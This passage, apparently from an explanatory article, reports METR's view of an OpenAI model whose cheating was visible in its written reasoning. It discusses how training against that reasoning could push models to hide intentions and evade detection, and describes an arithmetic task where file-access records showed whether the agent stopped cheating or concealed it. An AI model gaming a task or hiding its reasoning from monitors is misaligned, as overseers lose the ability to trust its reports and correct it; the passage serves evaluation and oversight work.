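METR found it somewhat reassuring that the faults were so visible, which it attributes partly to OpenAI not training against the model's written reasoning. Such training would put more pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection, and an outside evaluator without deep access to the developer's systems could not rule that out. In the arithmetic task, the record of opened files showed whether the agent had stopped cheating or learned to hide it. A designer who penalises detected cheating needs a similar check that doesn't affect the reward.
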